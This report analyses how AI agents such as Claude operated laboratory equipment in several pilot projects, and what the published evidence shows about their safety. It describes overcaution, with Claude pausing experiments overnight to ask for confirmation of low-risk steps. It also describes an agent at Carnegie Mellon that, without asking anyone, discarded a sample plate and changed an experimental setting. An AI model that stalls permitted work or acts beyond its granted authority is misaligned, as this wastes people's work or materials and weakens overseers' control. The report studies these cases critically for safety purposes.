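Good results from the script do not show that the agent is safe. The script runs the same code in every trial, so 700 trials are good evidence of how it will handle the next similar fault. An agent chooses new actions as it works, and its choices can change with its instructions, earlier results or a new version of the model. Claude could have tried something dangerous while developing the script, and the 99.3 per cent figure would not show it because QuEra measured only the finished script.

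The tuning results show that Claude could make thousands of small adjustments to a working laser without serious trouble. They don't show that the script is reliable either, because recovering a laser after a hard knock requires much larger movements of the coarse controls, and QuEra's automatic reversal was designed for settings that can simply be put back.

Without the agent, Claude's script can handle only the faults its code covers, as with QuEra's handwritten version, although it covers more of them. An agent that stayed in control might find a new solution but could also make a new mistake, so the script is safer for a fault that recurs often and has a known remedy.

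Neither result provides much evidence about the rest of a quantum computer. The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Uses Anthropic AI Agent to Automate Critical Quantum Computer Process* notes that the pilot covered a single subsystem. QuEra expects the method to work on others but has published no test results for them.

### Hardware faults and overnight pauses

Claude could not diagnose problems in the physical hardware because, QuEra explains, it understood the rig only through its programs. For example, a loose mount and a bad setting might produce similar readings, and an agent that can change only the settings may keep changing them. QuEra does not say how often hardware problems occurred or how long people took to find them, so it is unclear how much human help the "unattended" work needed.

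Claude also often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer at night, so some experiments stayed paused until morning. The tuning run completed about 23 experiments an hour, so an eight-hour pause at that pace would mean roughly 180 fewer experiments. QuEra accepted the delay, telling Anthropic that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

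That is a sensible preference for this testbed, where a pause only delays the work and a wrong command could damage expensive equipment. Elsewhere, waiting can do harm, for example when a living sample deteriorates before the agent gets an answer, so a laboratory also needs to decide what state the equipment should be in during a pause.

elmerdata.ai points to another cost of frequent requests, which is that people may start approving them by reflex. It recommends approving a defined procedure and a budget of materials in advance, so that the agent has to ask only about meaningful departures. On QuEra's laser, engineers could allow any tuning change that the system can automatically reverse, and require approval for large movements of the coarse controls. The agent could then work through most nights without a pause, and the requests that remained would deserve an engineer's attention.

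The pauses also seem to have come from Claude's judgment, since noze describes them as a response to what Claude considered risky. Another model used through MHS might continue where Claude stopped. A laboratory that depends on such pauses would need to require them in the equipment's software or retest for them whenever it changes the model.

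## Carnegie Mellon: six faults blocked and one experiment changed

Unlike QuEra, a team at Carnegie Mellon University reported a direct test of whether its system blocks unsafe actions. The team created six faults before letting an agent run an experiment through MHS, and each time the system blocked all device movement. Afterward, the agent ran the experiment, judged the result too poor, discarded the sample plate and ran a modified version without asking anyone.

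### Connecting the equipment

Three computers controlled the equipment, which consisted of a robotic arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras that watched the work. A plate is a tray of small wells that each hold a separate sample, and the reader measures the light from each well. According to noze, the three main instruments took commands in incompatible ways:

- the arm followed a scheduling program that watches a folder and carries out any job file it finds there;
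- the liquid handler accepted only scripts written for ActiveX/COM, an old Windows method for letting one program control another;
- the plate reader had no programming interface at all, only buttons and menus on a screen.

The plate reader lacks a programming interface, so the team had software operate its on-screen controls, according to elmerdata.ai. Anthropic says MHS does not yet work with such hardware, but this workaround makes the limitation less strict than that wording suggests. Control through a screen is usually fragile, though, because an unexpected pop-up window or an update that moves a button can break it.

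Even with that workaround, the team needed only about eight hours to write the drivers and a program to coordinate the devices. Anthropic adds that the experiments ran about three times faster than before, but doesn't say in its summary how many runs that comparison covers.

### Serial dilution and the dose-response curve

A dose-response experiment measures how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. Drug researchers use the resulting curve to find the EC50, the concentration that produces half the maximum effect. The University of Arizona's *Dose / Concentration Response* describes how the university's drug discovery centre ranks promising compounds by EC50, where a lower value means a more potent compound.

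Serial dilution produces the range of concentrations. At Arizona, the compounds start in the top row of a plate with eight rows. A robot adds solvent to the other rows, then dilutes the compounds step by step. If each step dilutes by a factor *d*, the concentration after *k* steps is

*c*ₖ = *c*₀ / *d*ᵏ

Eight wells that start at 200 µg/mL and halve each time would hold 200, 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 and 1.6 µg/mL. An error in the first well carries through to all the others, so the liquid handler has to be accurate from the first transfer. Carnegie Mellon used a coloured dye instead of a drug candidate, which kept the demonstration safe and made the dilution visible.

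### What blocked the six faults

The six faults were a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. noze says limits enforced by the MHS driver blocked them. elmerdata.ai says only that "the system" did, and Anthropic's short summary of the project doesn't mention the test.

noze's explanation is unlikely to cover all six. A driver that compares a requested value with a declared limit would not notice a missing plate, because the command to pick up the plate is the same whether or not the plate is there. All six faults concern the state of the equipment, so blocking them takes something more like an interlock. The table shows what each check would need to know and which components could plausibly perform it.

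| Fault | What the check needs to know | Component that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing plate | Whether a plate is in position | Image software or the agent, using a camera |
| Rotated plate | Which way round the plate is | Image software or the agent, using a camera |
| Busy reader | Whether the reader has finished | The reader's driver or the coordinating program |
| Disconnected camera | Whether images are arriving | The camera's driver or the coordinating program |
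| Unreachable device | Whether the device answers | The coordinating program |
| Active emergency stop | Whether someone has pressed it | The device, its driver or the coordinating program |

The case that the driver does the blocking is strongest for the emergency stop, which QuEra says MHS enforces at the hardware interface. When the reader is busy, the arm must not move, so either the arm's driver or a program above both devices has to check the reader's status. Somebody would have to write that check, though the shared table of device states that Bast developed at Janelia would make it easy to write.

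Who else benefits from the result depends on what blocked the faults. If the checks are part of MHS, every laboratory that adopts the standard gets them. If they are in Carnegie Mellon's coordinating program, other laboratories have to copy or rewrite them. If the agent noticed the faults by looking at camera images, the result depends on the model and could change with the next version. noze reports that the drivers written for these instruments will be published, which should help show which explanation is right.

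*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on the model alone. It tested more than 30 AI models on 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a laboratory workbench, fume hood and sink. The models had to spot hazards and plan a safe response, but not carry it out. Claude Opus 4 got 74.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, but its safety score was only 48.6 per cent when it had to write its own answers. People scored 92.0 and 87.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4 is several generations old and current models probably do better, but the gap between the two formats suggests that a model can recognise the right answer in a list and still miss the hazard in a picture.

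### What six out of six can support

Suppose the team had drawn its six faults at random from all the faults a laboratory might meet. The lowest blocking rate compatible with a perfect score, at 95 per cent confidence, is the rate *p* at which six successes in a row would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*p*⁶ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

The result would therefore support a claim that the system blocks at least 61 per cent of faults. A system that let one fault in ten through would still pass a test of this size more than half the time, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. To support a claim of at least 95 per cent, the system would have to block 59 random faults without a miss. A claim of at least 99 per cent would require 299.

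The 61 per cent figure is only illustrative, because the team chose the faults. People tend to choose faults they have thought of, which are also the ones they are most likely to have written checks for. The rate across all faults could therefore be lower.

The test is better evidence about the six particular faults, since it shows that the system could detect each one and stop in time. One success is fairly good evidence that a check written in ordinary code will work again. A camera check is less predictable, because a rotated plate may be obvious under bright light and hard to see when the lid reflects a lamp. A single success with a camera check is therefore weak evidence about the next hundred plates.

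False alarms also matter, because staff who face them often may look for a way to switch the checks off. A system that refused every command would block all six faults. Carnegie Mellon's system did not refuse everything, since it went on to complete the experiment, but neither noze nor elmerdata.ai reports how often it stopped when nothing was wrong.

### Conditions outside the test

The system blocked all six faults before any device moved, so the test covers problems present at the start. It doesn't show what happens if the arm drops a plate halfway to the reader or a camera fails while the arm is moving. Once the arm is moving, stopping immediately may be the wrong response, for example if it is holding an open plate over another instrument.

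elmerdata.ai asks for safety tests of rejected commands, conflicting actions, stale state and revoked access, with separate results for each. Stale state means that the system acts on an old reading. If the plate reader's software froze while the shared table still listed the reader as idle, a check for a busy reader would pass and the arm could try to load a plate into a closed instrument. A check on the age of each reading would catch this, provided that the driver records when it last heard from the device.

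Two agents, or an agent and a script, could send conflicting commands to the same arm. Each command may be safe alone, but together they could send a plate to an occupied position. According to elmerdata.ai, developers of a rival protocol criticise SiLA 2, the older instrument standard, for having no way to reserve a device for one user. It is not publicly known whether MHS has one. Revoking access could also be a problem at Carnegie Mellon, where the arm takes its commands from files in a folder. If somebody withdrew an agent's permission after the agent had written a job file, the arm might still carry out the job unless the system also cleared the folder.

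Faults can also occur together, and some pairs are harder to handle than either fault alone. If the camera is disconnected, for example, the system may be unable to detect a missing plate. Blocking work while the camera is disconnected is enough to handle this pair, but a laboratory that let work continue without the camera, perhaps because it often disconnected, would also lose the plate check.

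*LABSHIELD* also covers a wider range of responses than Carnegie Mellon's test. It sorts tasks into four levels of risk. An agent may carry out harmless tasks alone, must verify or correct its work at low risk, must stop and alert a person at moderate risk, and must refuse outright at high risk. The faults in Carnegie Mellon's test all required the system not to start, so a system could pass and still be poor at deciding whether to correct a problem, call someone or refuse.

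### The experiment the agent changed

With the fault test finished, the agent ran the dye dilution with a top concentration of 200 µg/mL. The signal saturated at high concentrations, meaning that adding more dye no longer raised the reading as it should. The fit was poor, with an R² below 0.9. R² measures how closely a fitted curve follows the data:

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

Here *y* is a reading, *ŷ* is the value the curve predicts and *ȳ* is the average reading. A perfect fit gives 1.

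A single saturated well can cause such a drop. For example, if the reading rose in proportion to the dye up to 100 µg/mL and then stayed flat, only the 200 µg/mL well in the eight-well series described earlier would read too low. A straight line through all eight points would then have an R² of about 0.83, but a new series starting at 100 µg/mL would fit a straight line perfectly.

The agent did much the same. It discarded the plate, took a fresh one, halved the top concentration to 100 µg/mL and ran the dilution again. The second curve fitted well and the agent accepted it. According to elmerdata.ai's account of the team's report, no person gave any input.

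For this dye, the change was sensible. With a real drug, a curve that flattens at high concentrations may show the drug's maximum effect, which researchers need to calculate the EC50. An agent that treated every flat top as saturation could remove those points. The remaining points might still fit closely, so a high R² would not rule out this mistake.

In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) asks what happens when the next decision is based on a wrong answer. At Carnegie Mellon, the agent's diagnosis of saturation determined the next experiment. If a partly blocked pipette tip had caused the poor fit instead, lowering the concentration range would not have fixed it, and the discarded plate might have been the best evidence of the fault.

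Repeating an experiment until it passes a threshold also risks accepting a faulty process. If such a process produced an acceptable curve one time in five, an agent allowed five attempts would get at least one acceptable curve 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Carnegie Mellon's agent needed only one rerun and had a good reason for it. Still, a reader of the final curve needs to know how many plates came before it, and elmerdata.ai argues that partners should therefore report all trials and exclusions.

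### Permission to operate and permission to change

Like the hypothetical incubator setting of 60 °C, both of Carnegie Mellon's dilution series would pass a driver's checks, because they are ordinary work for a liquid handler. Whether the agent should have run the second series depends on the experiment.

elmerdata.ai separates three powers that the agent used in the rerun: judging whether a measurement was good enough, using up a fresh plate, and changing an experimental setting partway through. A laboratory could grant any of them without the others. It might let an agent reject a poor curve but require a person to approve the new concentration range, or allow a repeat with the same settings but no changes.

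The harm from a mistake like this depends on the material. A plate of dye is easy to replace, but a biopsy from one patient may provide enough cells for only a single plate, and no limit on the liquid handler would stop an agent from wasting it. A change can also spoil a comparison. If a laboratory is testing two drugs over the same dose range and the agent halves the range for one of them, both curves may look good, but the laboratory can't compare the drugs at the highest dose as planned.

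Neither the type of command nor the level of physical risk is a reliable guide to what an agent should be free to do. As elmerdata.ai points out, a "read" command may start a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen, so a laboratory that restricted only writes could still lose a sample. Under the scheme in *LABSHIELD*, diluting a harmless dye would probably fall in the lowest risk level, where the agent may act alone, even if the dilution ruined the study.

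One could reply that Carnegie Mellon meant the agent to have this freedom, since the team designed the workflow so that the agent would evaluate the curve and decide whether to adjust the range. elmerdata.ai accepts that an expert would probably have made the same choice. Adjusting the range is also routine. In Tecan's *Rapid generation of dose-response curves for high throughput screening* (2015), a user praises a dispensing machine because it removes the need to look at initial curves and then create a different dilution series. The article comes from a vendor's magazine and promotes its product, but it describes these two steps, which the agent also carried out, as the usual practice.

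The reply is convincing for this experiment, in which the agent did what its designers intended and nothing of value was at risk, but it does not explain how the team set the boundary. elmerdata.ai finds no description of which settings the agent could vary, how much material it could use or when it would have had to ask a person. Without those details, another laboratory that gives an agent the same freedom cannot copy the limits that made it reasonable.

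A dilution experiment could need only a few such limits. A laboratory might allow one rerun, restrict the top concentration to a range chosen in advance, and require the agent to set the rejected plate aside until someone has inspected it. It could also leave the decision to a person, as the University of Washington did when its agent asked a researcher whether to stop a DNA-copying run. A driver that handles one command at a time cannot distinguish the first plate from the fifth, so the coordinating program would have to enforce these rules.

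## Genentech and Tetsuwan: physical faults that needed human help

Carnegie Mellon's agent correctly diagnosed why its first plate had failed. At Genentech, Claude misread errors caused by bubbles, and researchers had to explain what was happening in the well. Tetsuwan Scientific also had trouble with bubbles, but a camera detected them and the system proposed a sensible fix. Accounts differ on how much that recovery depended on a person.

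### The protein assay and the pipetting task

Genentech's proof of concept automated the bicinchoninic acid (BCA) assay, which measures the total protein in a sample. According to Opentrons, a maker of pipetting robots, protein changes the charge of copper ions, and each changed ion binds two molecules of BCA to form a purple compound that absorbs light at 562 nanometres. More protein gives a deeper purple. The laboratory works out the protein concentration by comparing each sample's colour with that of standards, which contain known amounts of bovine serum albumin (BSA), a protein from cow's blood.

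The comparison works only if the volumes are right. Hazlett-Klein warns in *Protein Assay* (2022) that even slight pipetting errors make the results less accurate. An error in the standards is especially harmful because it affects every sample. If a standard labelled 1,000 µg/mL really contains 950, the laboratory will record 1,000 for a sample of the same colour that also contains 950.

Claude's task was to choose how fast the liquid handler should pipette two liquids, water and BSA solution. Many pipettes move liquid with a piston and a cushion of air, and a thick liquid lags behind the piston. If the piston pushes too fast, pressure builds up in the air until the liquid leaves the tip in an uncontrolled way. According to noze, Claude had to match a transfer that an expert had made on the same plate. Genentech measured the gap as a root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is normally

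RMSE = √(Σ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)² / *n*)

Here *x*ᵢ is a result from Claude's transfers, *r*ᵢ is the expert's result and *n* is the number of comparisons. A perfect match gives zero.

| Liquid | Speed Claude chose | RMSE | Time to move 100 µL at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | About 140 µL/s | 0.016 | 0.7 seconds |
| BSA solution | 10 µL/s | 0.181 | 10 seconds |

Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable for that setup. The error for BSA was about 11 times that for water, but noze gives no units and doesn't say how closely two transfers by the same expert would agree. Without that comparison, the larger error could mean that 10 µL/s was a poor choice or just that BSA is hard to pipette.

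Claude also recovered without help when the liquid handler failed to pick up a pipette tip and when it failed to detect liquid in a well. Trying again is often the right response to such faults. For example, a tip that did not attach the first time may attach the second.

### How retrying made more bubbles

A viscous protein solution forms bubbles easily when a pipette stirs it. According to noze, the bubbles cause the tip to draw up the wrong volume, the sensors that detect the liquid's surface to give false readings, and the final optical measurement to be wrong.

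When bubbles caused an error, Claude changed the pipetting settings and tried again in the same well. This agitated the liquid and made more bubbles, so the next attempt was even less likely to work. The researchers told Claude that bubbles were causing the error and advised it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run. QuEra likewise found that Claude could not diagnose faults in its laser's hardware.

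Claude may have had little evidence of the cause. Neither noze nor elmerdata.ai mentions a camera in Genentech's setup, and a sensor misled by foam might produce the same kind of error as one that had briefly missed the liquid. Claude had already dealt with errors from brief misses by itself.

An agent could still infer from repeated failures that it should stop and ask for help, even if it knew nothing about foam. If a retry clears a passing fault 80 per cent of the time, three retries in a row would all fail only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008), so after three failures the cause is probably something a retry cannot fix.

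An error message at least tells the laboratory that something is wrong. A bubble that goes unnoticed can produce a believable but false result. Thermo Fisher's *Qubit™ Protein Assay Kit, 500 Assays*, a help page for a different protein test, warns that bubbles scatter light. In the BCA assay, the plate reader calculates absorbance from the light that gets through the well:

*A* = log₁₀(*I*₀ / *I*)

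*I*₀ is the light that enters the sample and *I* is the light that reaches the detector. If a bubble scatters a fifth of the light that should have reached the detector, the absorbance rises by log₁₀(1/0.8), or about 0.1. A sample with a true absorbance of 0.5 would read 0.6, and the laboratory would overestimate its protein by roughly a fifth.

### Why declared limits would not have prevented it

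A declared limit, such as TNW's example of a cap on a robotic arm's speed, blocks values that are dangerous in themselves. Claude's retries used ordinary pipetting commands, and neither noze nor elmerdata.ai suggests that any of them exceeded a limit. The harm came from the sequence of commands, because Claude tried again in the same well after a bubble error, while the same attempt in a clean well might have worked.

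Stricter limits would not have solved this. Genentech could have capped the speed at 10 µL/s for everything, but water would then have taken 14 times as long. A separate cap for BSA would have required the driver to have data on which liquid each well contained.

Even a limit for each liquid would miss some cases, because a safe command can become harmful as a well empties. Agilent, which makes laboratory instruments, warns users that its automation software calculates the mixing volume from the amount of liquid the well held at the start. If the robot has since removed some, the mixing volume can exceed what is left and introduce bubbles. For example, mixing with 80 µL may be fine in a well that holds 100 µL, but after the robot removes 50 µL, the same command can draw air into the tip.

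A rule about the sequence of steps would work better and would not need to detect foam. The program that coordinates the instruments could count failures in each well and block further work there after the second, or an interlock could require a clean well before the next attempt.

Under such a rule, the system would sometimes abandon a well that one more attempt would have saved. That matters little with BSA but could be serious with a rare sample, so a laboratory might prefer the system to pause and call someone. The rule should also apply to scripts that an agent writes, because they can also retry automatically.

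### Whether the lesson transfers

Genentech turned the advice about bubbles into what noze calls reusable liquid handling skills. In Anthropic's products, a skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task requires it. Researchers should therefore not have to repeat the advice in every new session.

noze groups these skills with QuEra's relocking script, as cases in which the agent produces something deterministic and then leaves. That comparison is doubtful if Genentech's skills are mainly text. QuEra's script runs without a model, whereas a model has to read a written skill, recognise that it applies and follow it. A skill of this kind is closer to a limit that appears only in the reference file.

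Neither Anthropic nor noze reports testing the skills on another liquid, machine or model. The advice to mix less may not suit every liquid. Agilent says that more viscous solutions generally need more mixing cycles and that users have to find the right number by experiment. An agent that mixed too little could avoid foam but leave the sample uneven, which would make the measurement wrong without causing an error message.

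A useful test would give the same faults to agents with and without the skills, with only some of the faults caused by bubbles. A dirty sensor, for instance, might produce the same error as foam, but moving to a clean well would not fix it. The test should count both how often an agent abandons a good well and how often it keeps stirring a bad one. If it counted only the second, an agent that blamed every error on bubbles would get a perfect score.

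### Tetsuwan's bubbles

Tetsuwan makes ResearchOS, software that turns experiments described in ordinary language into instructions for laboratory robots. With MHS, a researcher can ask for a five-minute spin at 15,000 revolutions per minute without naming a centrifuge. noze says that ResearchOS then searches the network for a compatible centrifuge and converts the request into that machine's settings.

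The conversion has to preserve the physical effect as well as the number. The force on a sample, as a multiple of gravity, is about 1.118 × 10⁻⁵ × *r* × *N*², where *r* is its distance from the centre in centimetres and *N* is the speed in revolutions per minute. At 15,000 revolutions per minute, the force is about 12,600 times gravity at 5 cm from the centre and about 20,100 times at 8 cm. Both centrifuges could be within their speed limits and one could still damage the sample. noze doesn't say whether ResearchOS corrects for this.

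During Tetsuwan's DNA tests for the creek study, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that the robotic arm was holding. The tube contained master mix, the blend of reagents that goes into every reaction. According to noze, the system looked for other devices on the network and sent a proposal over Slack to move the tube to a centrifuge and spin it gently. Spinning is a standard remedy for bubbles, and Thermo Fisher also recommends it.

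Tetsuwan's system did better than Claude had at Genentech, but it had an easier problem. The camera had already identified the bubbles, so the system only had to choose a remedy. A laboratory worried about foam may therefore benefit more from adding a camera than from waiting for a model that understands physics better.

### Who carried the sample

elmerdata.ai says that Anthropic describes the agent as finding a centrifuge on the network and sending it commands. According to the same blog, Tetsuwan's own report adds a person. In that version, the recovery began with sealing the plate. The system then asked an operator over Slack to carry the plate to a centrifuge outside the robot's working area, and after the spin, it asked the operator to carry the plate back. elmerdata.ai considers both accounts true but criticises Anthropic's for leaving the person out.

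The criticism relies on elmerdata.ai's summary of Tetsuwan's report, which differs from noze's account in some details. noze describes a tube in the arm's grip, while elmerdata.ai first mentions a tube and then says the operator carried a plate. The two could be describing different stages of the work or different incidents. noze also mentions the Slack proposal, which suggests that people were involved in that version too, but it doesn't say who moved the tube. The system probably chose the remedy and a person probably did the carrying, but confirming this would require checking Tetsuwan's report.

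A person who carries a sample can also prevent accidents by checking that the seal is tight and that an equal weight sits on the opposite side of the rotor. An unbalanced centrifuge can shake violently and damage itself. A laboratory that replaced the person with a second robotic arm would need sensors or interlocks to make the same checks. The centrifuge's log might not show whether a person or an arm loaded the sample, because it could record the same spin in both cases.

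### Conflicting counts and missing steps

Tetsuwan also tried to predict how precisely its liquid handler would pipette. Its tests covered 9,143 dispenses, 300 types of transfer and four liquids. Elmerdata.ai reports that the company traced about a third of the variation to evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than to pipetting. Tetsuwan knew about the effect but had not expected it to be so large. One of its corrections was to randomise the order of the dispenses, so that a pattern of evaporation across the plate would not look like a pipetting error.

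The final model predicted precision about 12 per cent better than the manufacturer's specification. Anthropic reports that the model won 31 of 45 comparisons, with a *p*-value of about 0.001, while Tetsuwan reports 33 of 45 and about 0.003. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the model and the specification were equally good. elmerdata.ai calculates that 31 wins would give 0.008 or 0.016, depending on whether the test counts lopsided results in one direction or both.

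Anthropic's *p*-value therefore fits Tetsuwan's count of 33 wins but not Anthropic's own count of 31. For 33 wins, the exact *p*-value is 0.0012 one-sided and 0.0025 two-sided, close to the two published values. The simplest explanation is that 31 is a mistake and that one company used a one-sided test and the other a two-sided test, though neither has confirmed this.

The model beats the specification on either count, so this error would probably not mislead another laboratory, but leaving out a human step could. Anthropic plans to include findings from the preview in its guidance on using MHS safely, and other laboratories may copy what it describes. A laboratory that believed Tetsuwan's recovery was fully automatic might run the same procedure overnight, with nobody there to carry the sample.

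## Janelia, Washington and Automata: what is left to a person

Three other early users divide the work differently from Tetsuwan. At Janelia, a limit on the laser restricts what an agent can do to a sample. At the University of Washington, an agent watches a reaction and a researcher decides when to stop it. At Automata, Claude proposes a repair and the company's software decides whether to carry it out.

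### The laser limit at Janelia

Virginie Ruetten, a scientist in Janelia's Ahrens lab, studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress. She images zebrafish with a two-photon microscope, which scans a laser through living tissue and records the light that fluorescent molecules give off. Her rig used to need seven programs from different vendors. According to noze, she had to launch them in a fixed order, and the detectors ran in MATLAB while the cameras ran elsewhere. MHS replaced this setup with one shared table of device states, the method Bast developed. Adding a camera now takes minutes instead of days.

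Ruetten also told elmerdata.ai that MHS enforces limits on each device, so an agent cannot accidentally apply enough laser power to bleach a sample. Bleaching permanently stops fluorescent molecules from glowing. An agent could easily cause it while trying to brighten a dim image, because the signal in two-photon microscopy rises with the square of the laser power. Doubling the power makes the image four times brighter but also speeds up the bleaching.

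A cap on power removes the worst errors but does not fully protect the sample, because damage also depends on how long the laser scans and over what area. The average exposure is

*H* = *Pt* / *A*

where *P* is the power, *t* is the scanning time and *A* is the area. At the same power, an hour of scanning delivers 60 times as much light as a minute. If the agent zooms in to a field half as wide and half as high, each part of that field receives four times as much light. To prevent this, a laboratory would need a limit on total exposure, and some program would have to keep a running count.

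The units of the cap matter too. Many microscope programs set laser power as a percentage. Unless someone has calibrated that percentage in watts, a cap of 40 per cent limits only a control voltage. If the laboratory installed a laser twice as powerful, the same cap would allow twice as much light.

Neither noze nor elmerdata.ai gives the value of Ruetten's limit, its units or who chose it. Neither mentions a test in which an agent sent a command for too much power. Ruetten's statement is useful as a scientist's account of how her rig works, but a record of refused commands would be stronger evidence.

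### MBF's plans for ScanImage

MBF Bioscience is planning similar checks for many more microscopes. Its ScanImage software runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories, according to Anthropic. During the preview, the company is testing how agents operate ScanImage within bounds that the devices declare. The driver is not yet available to customers or partners.

ScanImage will validate a complete configuration before it prepares the microscope to record, which can catch problems that checking each value separately would miss. For example, a power setting and a zoom setting might both be within range but together put too much light on a small area. ScanImage could reject the combination if somebody had written a rule for it, but MBF doesn't list ScanImage's rules.

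During a recording, agents will be able to change only a deliberately short list of settings, which MBF doesn't name. If laser power or zoom is on the list, ScanImage would need to repeat the combined check after every change. Agents will also be able to read images as they arrive and follow the microscope's progress, which should help them tell a slow run from a failing one.

An emergency stop will skip the command queue and reach the hardware at once. If it had to wait behind 200 commands that each took 50 milliseconds, it would arrive 10 seconds late, and the laser might stay on the whole time.

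One check requires a person to commission ScanImage properly before the MHS interface will operate. This normally means setting up ScanImage and testing it on that particular microscope, so the person should find faults such as a scanner wired the wrong way round before an agent uses the microscope.

MBF's general description of MHS safeguards, including the phrase "by default", closely matches Strands Agents' description. Both may have taken it from Anthropic, so the two statements should not count as independent confirmation.

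### The question at the University of Washington

Zihao Song, the doctoral student behind the University of Washington project, had tried to automate laboratory work before. Those attempts took weeks and failed, according to elmerdata.ai. Song had a strong reason to try again, because designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour.

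One of Song's tools supervises quantitative PCR (qPCR), which copies a target DNA sequence through repeated heating and cooling and measures the amount of DNA as it grows. After *n* cycles, the number of copies is

*N* = *N*₀(1 + *E*)ⁿ

where *N*₀ is the starting number and *E* is the efficiency, from 0 to 1. At perfect efficiency the DNA doubles with every cycle, until the ingredients start to run out and the curve flattens. Researchers who need the DNA for a later experiment often want to stop before then, because extra cycles can distort the mix of sequences. The right moment varies between samples, so without an agent somebody has to watch the curve.

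Anthropic says that the agent watches the curves and "halts the procedure at the right moment". elmerdata.ai says that before halting, the agent recognises the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent halts the reaction and moves the machine to a 4 °C hold, which keeps the DNA stable. The two descriptions are compatible, but Anthropic's leaves out that a person makes the decision.

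The question lets the researcher tell the agent to continue if it would stop too early. If the agent fails to recognise the pattern, though, it never asks the researcher. A maximum number of cycles, which laboratories normally program into the machine, would at least end such a run.

Neither Anthropic nor elmerdata.ai explains what happens if the researcher doesn't reply. At QuEra, unanswered questions left experiments paused overnight, but a qPCR machine might keep cycling. At two minutes per cycle, a ten-minute delay would add five cycles, which could multiply the DNA by up to 32. For a run that makes DNA for later use, the laboratory could have the machine go to the 4 °C hold if nobody answers in time, because a researcher can usually add cycles later. That default would be worse for a run that measures the starting amount of DNA, since a weak sample might not have produced a signal yet.

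elmerdata.ai argues that a person's approval means little unless the person sees the relevant evidence, has time to assess it, understands the alternatives and can refuse. Here the most useful evidence is the curve itself. If the agent sends it with the question, the researcher can check the agent's reading. If the agent sends only a recommendation, the researcher has little basis for disagreeing. elmerdata.ai doesn't report which of these Song's agent does.

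MHS did not require this arrangement. Carnegie Mellon's agent used the same standard and reran an experiment without asking anyone, so the difference came from how each team designed its workflow.

Song also connected a liquid handler to a robotic arm so that the two machines could pass plates to each other. The arm uses Hugging Face's LeRobot library, according to noze. Anthropic and the trade publication R&D World both call these handoffs "collision-free", but neither explains what prevents a collision or how many handoffs the machines completed. An interlock could hold the arm back until the liquid handler had moved its pipettes out of the way. A script with fixed timings could also work on a normal day, but the arm might hit the pipettes if the liquid handler ran late.

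### Automata's missing rack

Asking a person is expensive when the experiment cannot wait. Automata (2026) gives the example of an overnight cell culture run, where an error could ruin the experiment and set a laboratory back by months. The day after the MHS launch, the company published a demonstration in which its LINQ software recovered from an error without an operator:

1. A robotic arm went to collect a rack of tubes and did not find it. LINQ registered an error, at which point most scheduling programs would stop and wait for a person.
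2. LINQ called Claude through MHS. Cameras on the bench confirmed that the rack was not in its place, and the system located it in a centrifuge.
3. Claude proposed that the arm take the rack out of the centrifuge, put it on a scanner and repeat the scan that had failed.
4. LINQ assessed the proposal and replanned the run to include it.
5. The system checked the camera again, and LINQ then cleared the error and continued the run.

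LINQ makes the final decision at two points, before the arm moves and before the run resumes. Automata doesn't say what LINQ checks at either point. Ordinary software could check whether the arm can reach the centrifuge and whether the scanner is free. It is harder to judge from a photograph whether the rack is in the right place, and Automata doesn't say whether Claude or LINQ interprets the second camera image. If Claude does, LINQ's last check relies on the same model that proposed the repair, which could misread the second image in the same way as the first.

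The scan could be a more independent check. If the scanner reads a barcode, a successful scan would confirm that the arm had picked up the right rack without relying on Claude to tell the racks apart. QuEra's relocking script took a similar precaution by requiring two different measurements to agree.

Finding the rack may also be only part of the repair. Automata lists loading mistakes and changes in the order of a run among the likely causes of errors. After a change in order, the tubes in the centrifuge might have been spun twice or not at all, and neither a camera nor a barcode would reveal this. To catch it, LINQ would have to compare the rack's history with the steps the experiment requires, and Automata doesn't say whether it does.

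Automata says that misplaced labware accounts for roughly 80 per cent of errors associated with the robotic arm. This figure shows that the problem is common but doesn't measure how often Claude can solve it. The company's single example, a vendor's demonstration, shows that the recovery can work, but the company gives no number of attempts, no failure rate and no case in which LINQ rejected a proposal.

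A failure rate would be most useful if Automata also reported what happened after each failure. Suppose a laboratory had 200 misplaced racks a year and the system handled 98 per cent of them correctly. The other four would cause little trouble if LINQ stopped and called an operator, but they could ruin a study if LINQ continued with the wrong tubes.

People make such mistakes too, and a tired researcher can pick up the wrong rack. elmerdata.ai argues that the fair comparison is with a laboratory's current process, including its failures, its delays and the 4 a.m. plate changes that Song described. For a common fault with a simple remedy, an automatic repair may well be safer than waiting until morning, but Automata has not published the figures needed to check this.

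Some faults still need an operator to fix them, though the system can identify the cause. Automata mentions a wrongly arranged liquid handler and a room too hot for an incubator to hold its temperature. On its machine for purifying DNA and RNA, QIAGEN is trying a similar division of work, in which agents would help find a fault and guide the operator through the recovery.

The approval arrangements differ as follows:

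| Project | Who sets the limit | Who proposes the action | Who approves it | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janelia, laser power | Not stated; MHS enforces it | Agent | No approval step described; the device limit blocks excess power | A scientist's description, with no reported test |
| MBF Bioscience, ScanImage | Devices declare bounds; the driver restricts changes during a run | Agent or other software | ScanImage validates the configuration; no human approval described | A description of the planned checks, with no results yet |
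| University of Washington, qPCR | Not stated | Agent | Researcher | A description of the workflow, with no error rate |
| Automata, missing rack | Not stated | Claude | LINQ | One vendor demonstration, with no failure rate |

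## What Anthropic promised to publish, and what open release changes

Anthropic could fill many of these gaps by publishing what its partners learn during the preview, and it has promised to publish some of it. At launch, it made four commitments related to safety but set no calendar date for any of them.

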